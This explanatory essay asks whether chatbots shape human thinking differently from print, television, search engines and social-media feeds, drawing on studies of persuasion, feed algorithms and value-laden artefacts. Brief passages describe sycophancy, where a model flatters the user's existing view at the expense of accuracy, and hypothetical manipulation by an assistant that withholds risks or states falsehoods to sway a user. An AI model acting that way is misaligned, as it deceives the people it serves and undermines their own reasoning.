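# Whether AI systems shape human thinking in ways earlier technologies did not, and what that means for developers' values

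## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It writes its answers using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. People now ask it questions they once took to a search engine, a doctor or a friend, and the answers can change what they believe and do.

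Researchers disagree about whether this differs from what books, newspapers and search engines did before, and about what it implies for the companies that build the models. Some writers conclude that developer values, the judgments of what is true, good or appropriate that a developer's choices build into a model, matter more than the values of earlier toolmakers did. Two researchers at the University of Zaragoza, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, come close to the full argument. They warn that a small number of AI developers could nudge the values of whole populations, an influence for which they see "no clear precedent". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

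1. The answers that AI systems give change what people believe and choose.
2. Earlier tools did not do this, or did not do it in this way.
3. The direction of the change depends on choices that developers make.
4. A few developers reach a very large number of people.

Therefore, developers' values matter more than the values of earlier toolmakers did.

Premise 2 has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, earlier tools carried out somebody's purposes without changing how people think. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno reject this because, in their account, writing, print, the calculator and the search engine all changed how people think. They defend the weak reading, which is that print took generations to change opinion, through a process historians can partly trace, whereas chatbots act within months or years, across the globe, in conversations that outsiders rarely see.

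The conclusion depends on premise 2 mainly for the word "more". Without it, the other three premises still give a reason to care what developers value, much as people have long had reason to care what newspaper owners value. The argument also lacks a premise about how much the answers influence people. If they do so only very slightly, all four premises could be true and the conclusion would still have little importance.

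### One question about a housing plan

Suppose a town council wants to build 300 flats on the site of a disused bus depot. A resident who has not followed the matter asks a chatbot whether she should support the plan. Four of the answer's five paragraphs cover rents and the local housing shortage, and the last covers traffic and crowded schools. She comes away mildly in favour and signs the supporters' petition. Her belief and one of her choices have changed, which is what premise 1 requires.

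Fifteen years ago she would have typed the name of the depot into a search engine, found the council's page, a residents' group and a newspaper column, and weighed the considerations herself. The chatbot gave her the considerations already weighed, and it could also have answered follow-up questions about her own street. Premise 2 relies on this contrast, which is less sharp than it looks because the newspaper's editor also chose what to put first and the search engine also ranked its results.

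The company behind the chatbot had to decide what a good answer to a political question looks like, even though it almost certainly has no opinion about the bus depot. It had to decide whether the model should recommend anything, which sources it should rely on, and whether rent estimates come before neighbours' objections. A competitor that decided differently might have a chatbot that opens its answer with school places (premise 3). If several thousand of her neighbours ask the same model the same question, many will read an answer with a similar emphasis, as will people asking about similar plans in other towns (premise 4).

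Any step in this story could be false. She may have favoured the flats before she asked, or ignored the answer. The emphasis on rents may reflect the evidence rather than the developer's taste. Her neighbours may never ask a chatbot about the depot.

### Where the answer comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no settled way of answering questions. In a later stage, called post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers. For example, people or other models rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The model's tone, its readiness to give an opinion and the requests it refuses all depend heavily on post-training.

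A system prompt, which comes later still, is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually does not see. It might tell the model to lay out both sides of any local dispute. Companies other than the developer can also write system prompts. For example, an estate agency that runs a chatbot on its website, using another company's model, could write instructions that favour new building. The lean in the answer would then come from the agency, so premise 3 holds only to the extent that developers, and not their customers or users, set the direction.

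### Persuasion, manipulation and influence nobody intended

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026). In his account, persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. Manipulation also covers influence that bypasses a person's reasoning without any false statement, such as playing on guilt or panic. The chatbot uses persuasion if it gives the resident the council's rent figures and tells her where to find them, even if the selection is one-sided. Falsely telling her that the whole street has already signed would be manipulation.

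This distinction concerns how the influence works, which is a separate question from whether anybody wanted it. A campaign group might instruct a model to win supporters for the flats. But the resident's answer may have leaned towards building because of something in the model's training, without anybody in the conversation asking for it. This is called latent bias, and it can work entirely through accurate reasons. The resident can check each reason she is given, but it is much harder for her to notice one that is missing. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry in particular that people who mistake such an answer for neutral information may adopt the values in it without knowing.

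Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, fits premise 3 less well. Although the developer's training produces the tendency, the model encourages whatever view the user already seems to hold. If the resident had hinted that she disliked the flats, a sycophantic model would have encouraged her dislike.

Delegation means letting an AI system carry out part of a judgment or decision that the person would otherwise have made. Someone who has the chatbot decide which side to take, and sends the council the letter it drafts without looking at the plan, is clearly delegating, though asking it for background on the depot may not be delegation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think delegation matters more than exposure alone. They concede that nobody yet knows how common it is, because most studies record what people intend or report doing,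 not what they do when a decision has consequences.

### How a study measures a change of mind

To find out whether a chatbot changes opinions on the depot, researchers could ask participants to rate the sentence "The council should build the flats" from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). Participants are then randomly assigned to two groups. One discusses the plan with the chatbot, while the other, the control group, spends the same time discussing something unrelated, such as houseplants. Everybody rates the sentence again, either immediately or some days later. The attitude shift is the change in ratings among those who discussed the plan minus the change in the control group.

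Random assignment matters because people who choose to ask a chatbot about housing differ from people who do not, and may already be coming to favor the plan. In large groups, chance spreads such differences about evenly. The control conversation accounts for other causes of change between the two ratings, such as a participant reconsidering after the first questionnaire or reading the news. Some invented averages show how large the error can be without a control conversation.

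| Invented case | Discussed the plan | Control group | Attitude shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questionnaire makes people think again, and the chatbot adds to the change | 46 to 55 (+9) | 46 to 50 (+4) | 5 points |
| The questionnaire makes people think again, and the chatbot has no effect | 46 to 50 (+4) | 46 to 50 (+4) | 0 points |
| A newspaper reports that the plan is over budget | 46 to 45 (−1) | 46 to 40 (−6) | 5 points |

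Without a control group, a researcher would report an effect of 9 points when the chatbot contributed 5, and an effect of 4 points when it contributed nothing. The error would be worse with the budget story, because the researcher would conclude that the chatbot had turned people slightly against the flats when it had kept support from falling further.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If ratings of the flats have an SD of 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD. A shift of 0.3 on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 is also 0.2 SD, so the two count as equally large. But in a town where opinions are closer together, with an SD of 10, the same 5-point shift is 0.5 SD.

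An average also doesn't show how many people moved or how far. An average change of five points could mean that everyone shifted by five or that one person in ten shifted by fifty. Someone who goes from 40 to 45 still opposes the flats. Simon compares the average change of about 10 points in one large British experiment to going from mildly opposed to beer to lukewarm about it.

The control group's task also determines which premise a study can test. If the control group chats with an AI about houseplants, the study can show whether a conversation with an AI changes minds at all (premise 1). To compare AI with earlier tools (premise 2), the control group has to read a leaflet, watch a campaign advert or use a search engine. To test premise 3, every group discusses the plan with an AI, but the groups use models that their developers have trained or instructed differently. Testing premise 4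 requires counts of users.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, puts its weekly users at 1.2 billion, or about one in seven people if each user is a separate person. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that at a briefing on 2 December, OpenAI put the number for ChatGPT at more than 1.2 billion, of whom over 100 million pay. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task, though the sample leaves out people who sent nothing in their first four weeks.

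The figures for the "few developers" in premise 4 are less reliable. When it reported 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined. The comparison is OpenAI's own, and it probably leaves out the AI answers that other firms build into search engines and office software. OpenAI also claims that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five on Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company has not explained how it made this comparison, and cites an outside estimate of about 12% from mid-2025 data.

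OpenAI (2026) sorts ChatGPT messages by purpose. "Asking" means seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions, "doing" means requesting that ChatGPT perform a task, and "expressing" covers messages that do neither. Sherwood News reported that 49% of messages in a study running up to mid-2025 were asking and 40% were doing. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance made up around 29% of messages, with tutoring alone at roughly 10%. It also reported that information-seeking had grown from 14% to 24% and writing had fallen from 36% to 24%. The same three topics still led in 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) adds that asking remains the largest category outside work, while at work people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something.

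These usage shares cover individual accounts but not those managed by organisations. They also don't distinguish a question about the bus depot from one about pancakes, since both could count as guidance or information. The shares therefore show exposure, meaning how many people encounter a source of influence and how often, but not how much of that exposure involves contested topics. Exposure may soon depend less on users asking questions. Mediasat describes new OpenAI agents, called dots, that monitor a subscriber's connected email and calendar and raise matters unprompted.

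### Where the disagreement lies

Some people think AI influences human thinking in a way earlier technologies did not. They can cite *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), which argues that fluent conversation, close personalisation and a growing ability to act leave users vulnerable to inappropriate influence. Others think AI continues what writing, print and search engines already did to human thought, perhaps faster and for more people at once. Simon argues that the influence is small in practice, because it is much harder to get someone's attention and then change a view they already hold than to produce a persuasive text.

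The new-in-kind view and the continuity view differ on premise 2. Simon doubts premise 1: he accepts the experiments but questions how much of their effect lasts outside them. A person could consistently hold that AI resembles earlier media and has small effects, or that it is new but has so far changed very little.

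## The case that AI influences thought in a new way

The view that AI influences thought in a new way begins with a contrast between AI and simple tools. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (80,000 Hours, 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a hammer as "just an extension of my will" that does not push back, whatever he wants to hit. He puts an AI with goals entirely its own at the opposite extreme. The chatbot in the housing example falls somewhere in between, since it has no plan for the depot but did more than retrieve facts.

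In Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals*, Levin Brinkmann of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin acknowledges, like Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, that the artifacts people use have always changed culture. "What's new is that the artifact is produced by the technology itself," he says, and he thinks this allows a more fine-grained influence on people. Six features of chatbots make this claim specific.

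### Six features

People hold opinions for their own reasons, and the writer of a leaflet has to guess at them. If a resident objects to new flats because of parking on her street, a leaflet about schools and drainage will not persuade her. If she mentions parking to a chatbot, it can reply about parking, and if she doubts its figures, it can address that too. Gabriel and colleagues argue that dialogue of this kind opens up forms of influence that only other people used to have. A good doorstep campaigner can also answer each person's objections, but cannot visit everyone. *Just the Facts* (2026), which examines how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, sorts participants' comments on those conversations into categories, including one for people who noted that the AI addressed or anticipated their counterarguments.

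Chatbots also discuss almost any subject, whereas a tax program can mislead people only about tax. This breadth gives chatbots more chances to influence people, and it may also lead people to trust them on subjects where they haven't proved reliable. A chatbot's correct advice about a boiler, for example, is little evidence that its advice on planning policy is sound. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to overestimate what AI systems know, because the systems are trained on so much text and can write in so many styles.

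A chatbot also composes its answer. A search engine could rank the residents' group ninth, but it could not rewrite the group's page. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) contrasts the ranked list, which shows competing viewpoints and their sources, with the single synthesis that a chatbot presents. A chatbot that composes the answer controls its wording and what it omits as well as the order, so it can call the depot "derelict" or "historic". Brinkmann and others found a possible sign of this influence in 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release. According to Communications of the ACM, speakers had begun to use words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "meticulous". This is evidence of influence on speech, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno caution that adopting a model's vocabulary is not the same as letting it make a decision.

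A calculator also takes over a step of reasoning, but everyone who does the sum correctly gets the same result. When the resident weighs lower rents against crowded schools, the answer depends on how much each counts, so if the chatbot does the weighing for her, its answer includes a value judgment. *AI as Part of Self* therefore distinguishes handing over this kind of reasoning from using a device to remember things. Users who treat the model as an oracle also leave it to decide which sources deserve belief, and the paper calls this a transfer of "epistemic agency".

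People have always delegated some judgments to doctors and lawyers, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that chatbots are different. They say a client can challenge a lawyer and hold her responsible, while a chatbot may give a complete answer through opaque reasoning, with nobody professionally liable for it. They overstate the contrast a little, since a user can ask a chatbot for the opposing case far more cheaply than she can hire a second lawyer. Experiments on advice can measure how often people do this.

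A developer can change how a model behaves towards all its users with one update, whereas getting family doctors to change what they recommend takes years of guidelines and training, and some never change. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the American company Anthropic wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave, and includes the aim that Claude should "have good values". The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls this document the "final authority", with which any other training or instruction should be consistent. If Anthropic revises the document and retrains the model, the revised behaviour becomes the starting point for every conversation with the new version.

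However, users will not all get the same answer. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that small variations in what a user types can produce large ideological changes in the reply. Anthropic also says it published its document partly so that readers can tell intended behaviour from unintended, so it evidently does not expect complete control.

Finally, the answers look like neutral information. The resident would allow for bias in a leaflet from the building firm because she knows what the firm wants. An evenly worded answer with no byline shows no such motive, so she may accept the same claims at face value. Gabriel and colleagues trace the risk to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. They write that this bias could lead people to see an assistant as a "relatively neutral backdrop" to their lives. But people do not always defer to machines. Ferraz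 de Arruda and Moreno cite some experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm, and others in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

### Values the user did not choose

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno combine several of these features into an argument about what they call implicit value transmission:

1. Language models encode values, meaning preferences about what makes an outcome good, an action reasonable or a response appropriate.
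2. Users did not choose these values, which come from the training process and from companies' design decisions.
3. Users often take the answers for neutral information, when they are in fact advice that depends on values.
4. Users may therefore import the values into their own decisions without knowing it.
5. Across a population, this would push people's values in directions that a small number of developers determine.

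In the housing example, an answer that puts rents first may give the interests of people who want to move to the town the same weight as those of people who already live there. The resident never asked how to weigh those interests, but she could absorb the answer's view and apply it to the next plan without consulting anyone. Hannah Rose Kirk, an Oxford researcher, similarly told Communications of the ACM that a system that learns from the habits and preferences of a small or homogeneous group may pass that group's values on to some of its users.

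Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno see no clear precedent for the fifth step, and no established system for governing it. They also describe how this influence could reinforce itself. Developers train new models on what people write and do, and if current models have already shaped those people, the values they absorbed will reach the next model as ordinary human data. Filtering machine-written text out of the training data would not help, because people would have written this text themselves.

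The evidence is better for the early steps than for the later ones. For the first, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite studies that found consistent political and cultural leanings in widely used models. They then cite trials in which models shifted people's stated positions at least as well as human persuaders did. Together, these findings make the fourth step plausible, but neither kind of study tests whether people who ask ordinary questions come away with the model's values. The two researchers are more cautious about the present than their phrase about precedent might suggest. They do not claim that language models are uniquely dangerous among information technologies, and they allow that AI advice could make people's decisions more varied by showing them alternatives they would not have considered.

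### Influence and autonomy

Gabriel and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, spend much of their chapter on when influence becomes wrong. They understand autonomy as a person's ability to direct her own life, which requires freedom from anything that undermines her capacity to reflect and decide rationally. Persuasion generally respects that capacity, but manipulation does not. For example, a fitness assistant that a company has trained to keep people engaged manipulates them if it withholds the risks of overtraining.

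They make an exception even for good reasons given honestly. Some choices, such as whether to have children, change what a person values, and she cannot know beforehand what the result will be like. On one philosophical view they discuss, a person's autonomy includes finding out who she will become by making such a choice, and an adviser can intrude on that without saying anything false.

People can also be only partly aware of an influence. The resident may know that the chatbot affected her opinion but have no idea how. When a system keeps adjusting to what its users seem to like, it can also be hard to tell whether it has learned their interests or created them. If she asks for more and more articles about housing, the system's records could look the same either way. Gabriel and colleagues add that people who hand over more of their thinking may get worse at it for lack of practice.

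Most of this describes possible harms. Several of the mechanisms come from research on how people influence one another, and Gabriel and colleagues say that AI assistants would gain influence this way only if the same psychology applies when people interact with AI.

### Machines that produce culture

In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) make the broader claim that intelligent machines are changing whole cultures, not only individual users. They define culture as information that people learn from one another and that can affect how they behave, and they describe its history as a form of evolution. Variation is the range of ideas and practices available, transmission is how these pass between people, and selection is how some spread while others disappear. In Europe between 1300 and 1600, gunpowder from China added variation, the printing press changed transmission,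 and a revived interest in classical ideals changed selection. They argue that intelligent machines are changing all three at the same time.

Recommender systems mostly affect selection, because they choose which existing posts or films a website shows each visitor. Language models affect transmission, because they can store knowledge as a book does and explain it as a teacher does. Brinkmann and colleagues rely heavily on the board game Go as their example of machines producing something new. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. It estimated the chance that a human would play its most famous move at 1 in 10,000, and it had probably arrived at such moves by playing against itself. Professional play had hardly improved since 1950, but it improved suddenly after the match. Players copied the program and also began making moves that neither they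 nor AlphaGo had made before.

Go is a favourable case because everyone can see who won. *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment in which people imitated an AI's unintuitive but better solution, yet the people who learned after them did not adopt it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) found that such discoveries can last in a human population under three conditions, including that people can learn the discovery and pass it on, and that they can recognise its advantage. An opinion about housing density is easy to pass on, but no final score shows whether it is better than its rivals. We therefore cannot infer from the Go results whether values would spread from machines in the same way.

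Brinkmann and colleagues also contrast AlphaGo with language models, which mainly learn to reproduce existing human work. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) compares their thesis with the view of Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large models resemble markets, bureaucracies and the printing press more than intelligent agents. Even if machines change culture, they do not necessarily spread their developers' values. Brinkmann and colleagues note that training on human ratings has given chatbots some traits their developers never intended, including more strongly stated political views.

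### Which features the conclusion needs

Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* argues that working out how honest, obedient or altruistic AI systems should be, and getting companies to build them that way, is among the most valuable things anyone can do today. The weaker claim that developers' values matter more than those of earlier toolmakers requires only two of the six features.

A million human advisers whom anyone could call for free at any hour might influence people enormously. They would answer every objection, discuss any subject, write their own advice, weigh the considerations for the caller and sound impartial. But each would follow their own judgment, and no company's values would set the overall direction. If one company instead wrote everything the advisers said and could rewrite it overnight, its values would matter a great deal, even if the advisers became duller and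 refused to take questions.

| Feature | If AI systems lacked it | Does the conclusion need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the user's own objections | Fewer people with settled views would change them | No |
| Covers every subject | Developers' values would matter on fewer subjects | No |
| Composes the content | Developers could favour some sources but not write the answer | Yes |
| Takes over steps of reasoning | Users would do more of the weighing themselves | No |
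| One update changes its conduct towards all users | Influence would have many separate authors | Yes |
| Looks like neutral information | Users could allow for a known lean | No |

The four features marked "no" can still determine whether the influence is large enough to worry about. The argument from imported values also depends on AI systems appearing neutral, since people who recognise a system's slant and accept it are not importing values unknowingly.

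The case for novelty requires that a company both compose what people read and be able to change it for everybody at once. A search company can change its rankings for everybody at once, but other people write the pages it ranks. A newspaper composes its own articles, but its rivals' readers see different ones. The case is strongest where one company does both for a very large public, but it still requires evidence that the company's choices, rather than the user's question or the facts, determine which way the answers lean.

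## The case that earlier technologies also shaped thought

MacAskill's hammer example makes earlier technology look simpler than it was. People learn what to think about a housing plan from newspapers, television and search engines, not from hammers, and chatbots are taking over the work of those earlier technologies. If those technologies also changed how people think, the strong reading of premise 2 is false, and the weak reading needs a more exact account of what is new.

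### Three things a technology can do

A speed bump slows every driver, including those who have never thought about road safety or who find the speed limit absurd. A bank with a credit-scoring rule refuses loans to anybody below a certain score, whatever the applicant thinks of the rule. In both cases, the technology enforces somebody's choice without having to change anyone's beliefs.

Clocks, maps, print and television can change how their users perceive and reason. Someone who owns a clock can sell her labour by the hour and think of an afternoon as wasted. If a planner's map shows the bus depot in the housing example as a blank grey rectangle, a councillor who has seen only the map may come to think of the site as empty, even if the mapmaker did not intend that.

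Search engines and social media feeds select what people read. A feed is the stream of posts a site shows each user, usually ordered by an algorithm.

One technology can do several of these things. Lenders use credit scores to enforce their rules, but the scores may also lead borrowers to judge their own reliability by a three-digit number. The claim that earlier tools only carried out their makers' purposes fits enforcement quite well but is much less plausible for maps and search engines.

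### Whether an artefact can have values

According to the value-neutrality thesis, a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and only the people who make and use it have values. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends the thesis in an essay named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs his argument in three steps:

1. If artefacts contain values in any non-trivial sense, people must be able to identify those values from the artefacts.
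2. People cannot identify values from artefacts.
3. Therefore, artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt uses the example of drawings for a road bridge, which give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed. He doubts that anyone could tell from them that one number is a human value and the other is just a measurement. He also understands a value as a person's endorsement of a state of affairs, which motivates that person to act, and it is hard to see how concrete could contain such an endorsement.

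Miller replies that the first step rests on confusing whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. City benches with high bars between the seats, for example, stop homeless people from sleeping on them, and most passers-by never notice this. He answers the second step with a test. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. The bench meets these conditions unless the bars are also there to help elderly people stand up.

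Miller thinks the question matters in practice because artefacts last. A value in a bench or a bridge can keep affecting people long after the designer has died. A language model differs from a bridge in this respect because its developer can revise it.

Neither Pitt's answer nor Miller's distinguishes AI from earlier technology. If Pitt is right, a language model contains no values either, and the values people attribute to it belong to its developer. He could also accept that television changed how people think and attribute the values to the broadcasters. If Miller is right, benches and models can both embody values.

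### The bridges over the Long Island parkways

Pitt's drawings refer to the best-known example on the other side of this debate. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described about 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, near New York, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Winner claimed that Robert Moses, who built many of the city's roads, parks and bridges between the 1920s and the 1970s, had them built low to keep buses off the parkways. That would have kept poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from the beaches.

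Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traces the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Caro based it on two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer whom Moses had supposedly told to build low, and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and inferred the motive. Joerges points out that American parkways already barred buses and trucks, with one exception that he knew of, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Long Island also had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads. According to Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*, the historian Kenneth Jackson also rejects the story, because the landscape architect in charge of the bridges said their height was due to cost.

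Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning, had his own doubts until he compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. History News Network reports that Moses's bridges were substantially lower, and that Campanella concluded Shapiro was right. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average eastbound clearance of the Southern State bridges as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four below eight feet. Campanella still agrees with Joerges that the ban on buses had nothing to do with race.

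His measurements are good evidence that the bridges were unusually low, but they can't show why. Under Miller's test, saving money would be another reasonable justification for the height, so the example depends on whether cost explains why Moses built lower than other parkway builders. Miller assumes the story is true only for the sake of argument.

Even in Winner's version, though, the bridges only enforced a choice. They kept families from reaching the beach by bus but did not require them to change their minds. If true, the story counts against the idea that technology is value-neutral, but it doesn't support the claim that earlier technologies shaped thought. It also illustrates how uncertain a maker's control can be. Joerges argues that black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by other routes and had other reasons for going elsewhere. He concludes that whatever social relations Moses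 wanted, he could not build them into his parkways.

### How a tool changes its user's point of view

In his theory of technological mediation, the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a technology comes between people and the world. It changes how the world appears to them and how they act in it, as well as extending what they can already do. In a passage that Miller quotes, Verbeek writes that a gun "helps to define situations and agents by offering specific possibilities for action". If one person in a quarrel is holding a gun, he is a potential gunman and the other person a potential victim before anyone fires. Verbeek therefore attributes a shooting to the combination of person and gun, without denying that people are responsible for what they do.

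Miller is sympathetic to the theory but notes that it relies on careful description of what it is like to use a tool, even though people's experiences differ. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, wrote that it was like becoming a superhero and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger. Neither man's experience can establish what guns do to people in general.

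Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* argues that a technology makes some uses more likely than others. People have killed with pillows as well as guns, but guns are far more biased towards killing. The essay cites the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who urged people to recognise that a medium affects them beyond the content it carries. On this view, television might change how a country argues about politics, whatever programmes it shows.

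Claims this broad are very hard to test because there is no control group once nearly everybody owns a television. Researchers can test narrower claims when a channel reaches some towns before others, or when two groups see the same pages in different orders.

### Television, search rankings and a reminder to vote

Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, covers 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had the channel on cable by the November 2000 election. Between 1996 and 2000, Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. Towns did not get the channel at random, so the result depends on how well the researchers allowed for other differences between the towns. The effect on viewers must have been larger than the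 effect on whole towns, but estimates of the share of viewers persuaded range from 3% to 28%, depending on how one counts the audience.

Search engines can influence political preferences through the order of their results, without writing any commentary themselves. In *The search engine manipulation effect* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants used a mock search engine to read about candidates. Everyone had access to the same pages, but some participants saw pages favouring one candidate first. Biased rankings shifted voters' preferences by 20% or more, and many participants showed no sign of noticing the bias.

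That figure is the proportional increase in a candidate's supporters, so a rise from 50 supporters to 60 in a group of 100 counts as 20%. The American participants were reading about an Australian election, on which few of them would have had settled views. The Indian experiment took place during a real campaign but used a single search session on an artificial site. The studies show that ranking alone can influence undecided people, but not how much a real search engine changes an election in which voters also hear from friends, parties and newspapers.

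On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a nonpartisan reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button saying they had voted. Of two much smaller groups, one saw the reminder without the pictures and the other saw no reminder. Robert Bond and colleagues used public voting records to compare turnout in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012). People who saw the reminder with their friends' pictures were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder, while the reminder alone had no detectable effect. The researchers estimated that the experiment produced about 340,000 extra votes, most of them from friends of the people who had seen the message.

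### Feeds, and why switching one off may change nothing

During the 2020 US election, Facebook and Instagram let academic researchers replace some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the sites, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other studies found little evidence that Google's search engine or YouTube's recommendations trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable content.

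Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might not undo the effects of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in each direction.

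Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved opinions in a conservative direction. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Across all questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

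Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these attitudes. The group in this comparison was about three times as large, so a small sample is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggest that people who saw the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and would have kept seeing their posts after leaving it. If that is right, the null result from 2020 may mean that the algorithms had already had their effect. This explanation is uncertain because people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from those who had kept the default.

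The political lean of X's feed may not have been its owner's choice. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company, but an earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content when Twitter introduced it in 2016. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one. An algorithm that promotes whatever attracts the most reactions could favour one side without anyone intending it, much as latent bias can arise in a language model.

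In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what people saw in their X feeds. For ten days in the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users ran a browser extension that sent their feeds to the researchers' server, where a language model identified posts expressing attitudes such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. It then moved these posts far down the feed for one group and inserted more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed as they were.

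Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group, and those who saw more gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder. Both differences were only just statistically significant. The researchers equate them to about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility, but they took the final measurements the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Anger and sadness also changed by about four to five points while people were reading, but there was no significant difference afterwards. The intervention had no detectable effect on time spent, reposts or likes.

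About three-quarters of the participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. One of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything." A company could make the same change to its own feed, and few users would be able to tell.

The two X experiments had different results for hostility between the parties, probably because they changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues identified hostile posts and cut people's exposure to them by 91%, whereas Gauthier and colleagues tested the feed as X had designed it. Leaving social media altogether may have a larger effect than changing the order of posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. A similar experiment in 2020 reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had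 set in advance.

Most of these effects are modest, and some of the best experiments found none. But they are enough to reject the strong reading of premise 2. Fox News changed some people's votes with content it produced, and X's algorithm changed some people's opinions by selecting content others had written.

### Language models as another cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with older cultural and social technologies rather than with intelligent agents. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, let people use information that others have accumulated. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, defines them as technologies that modify how culture passes from mind to mind. Better printing in the 18th century, for example, spread ideas that contributed to the Enlightenment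 and the French Revolution.

Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, coordinate large numbers of people by simplifying complicated matters. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less without knowing anything about the harvest. The price is useful because it leaves out nearly all the detail, but people can easily neglect what is missing. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which before the 2008 financial crisis reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to growing instability in the housing market.

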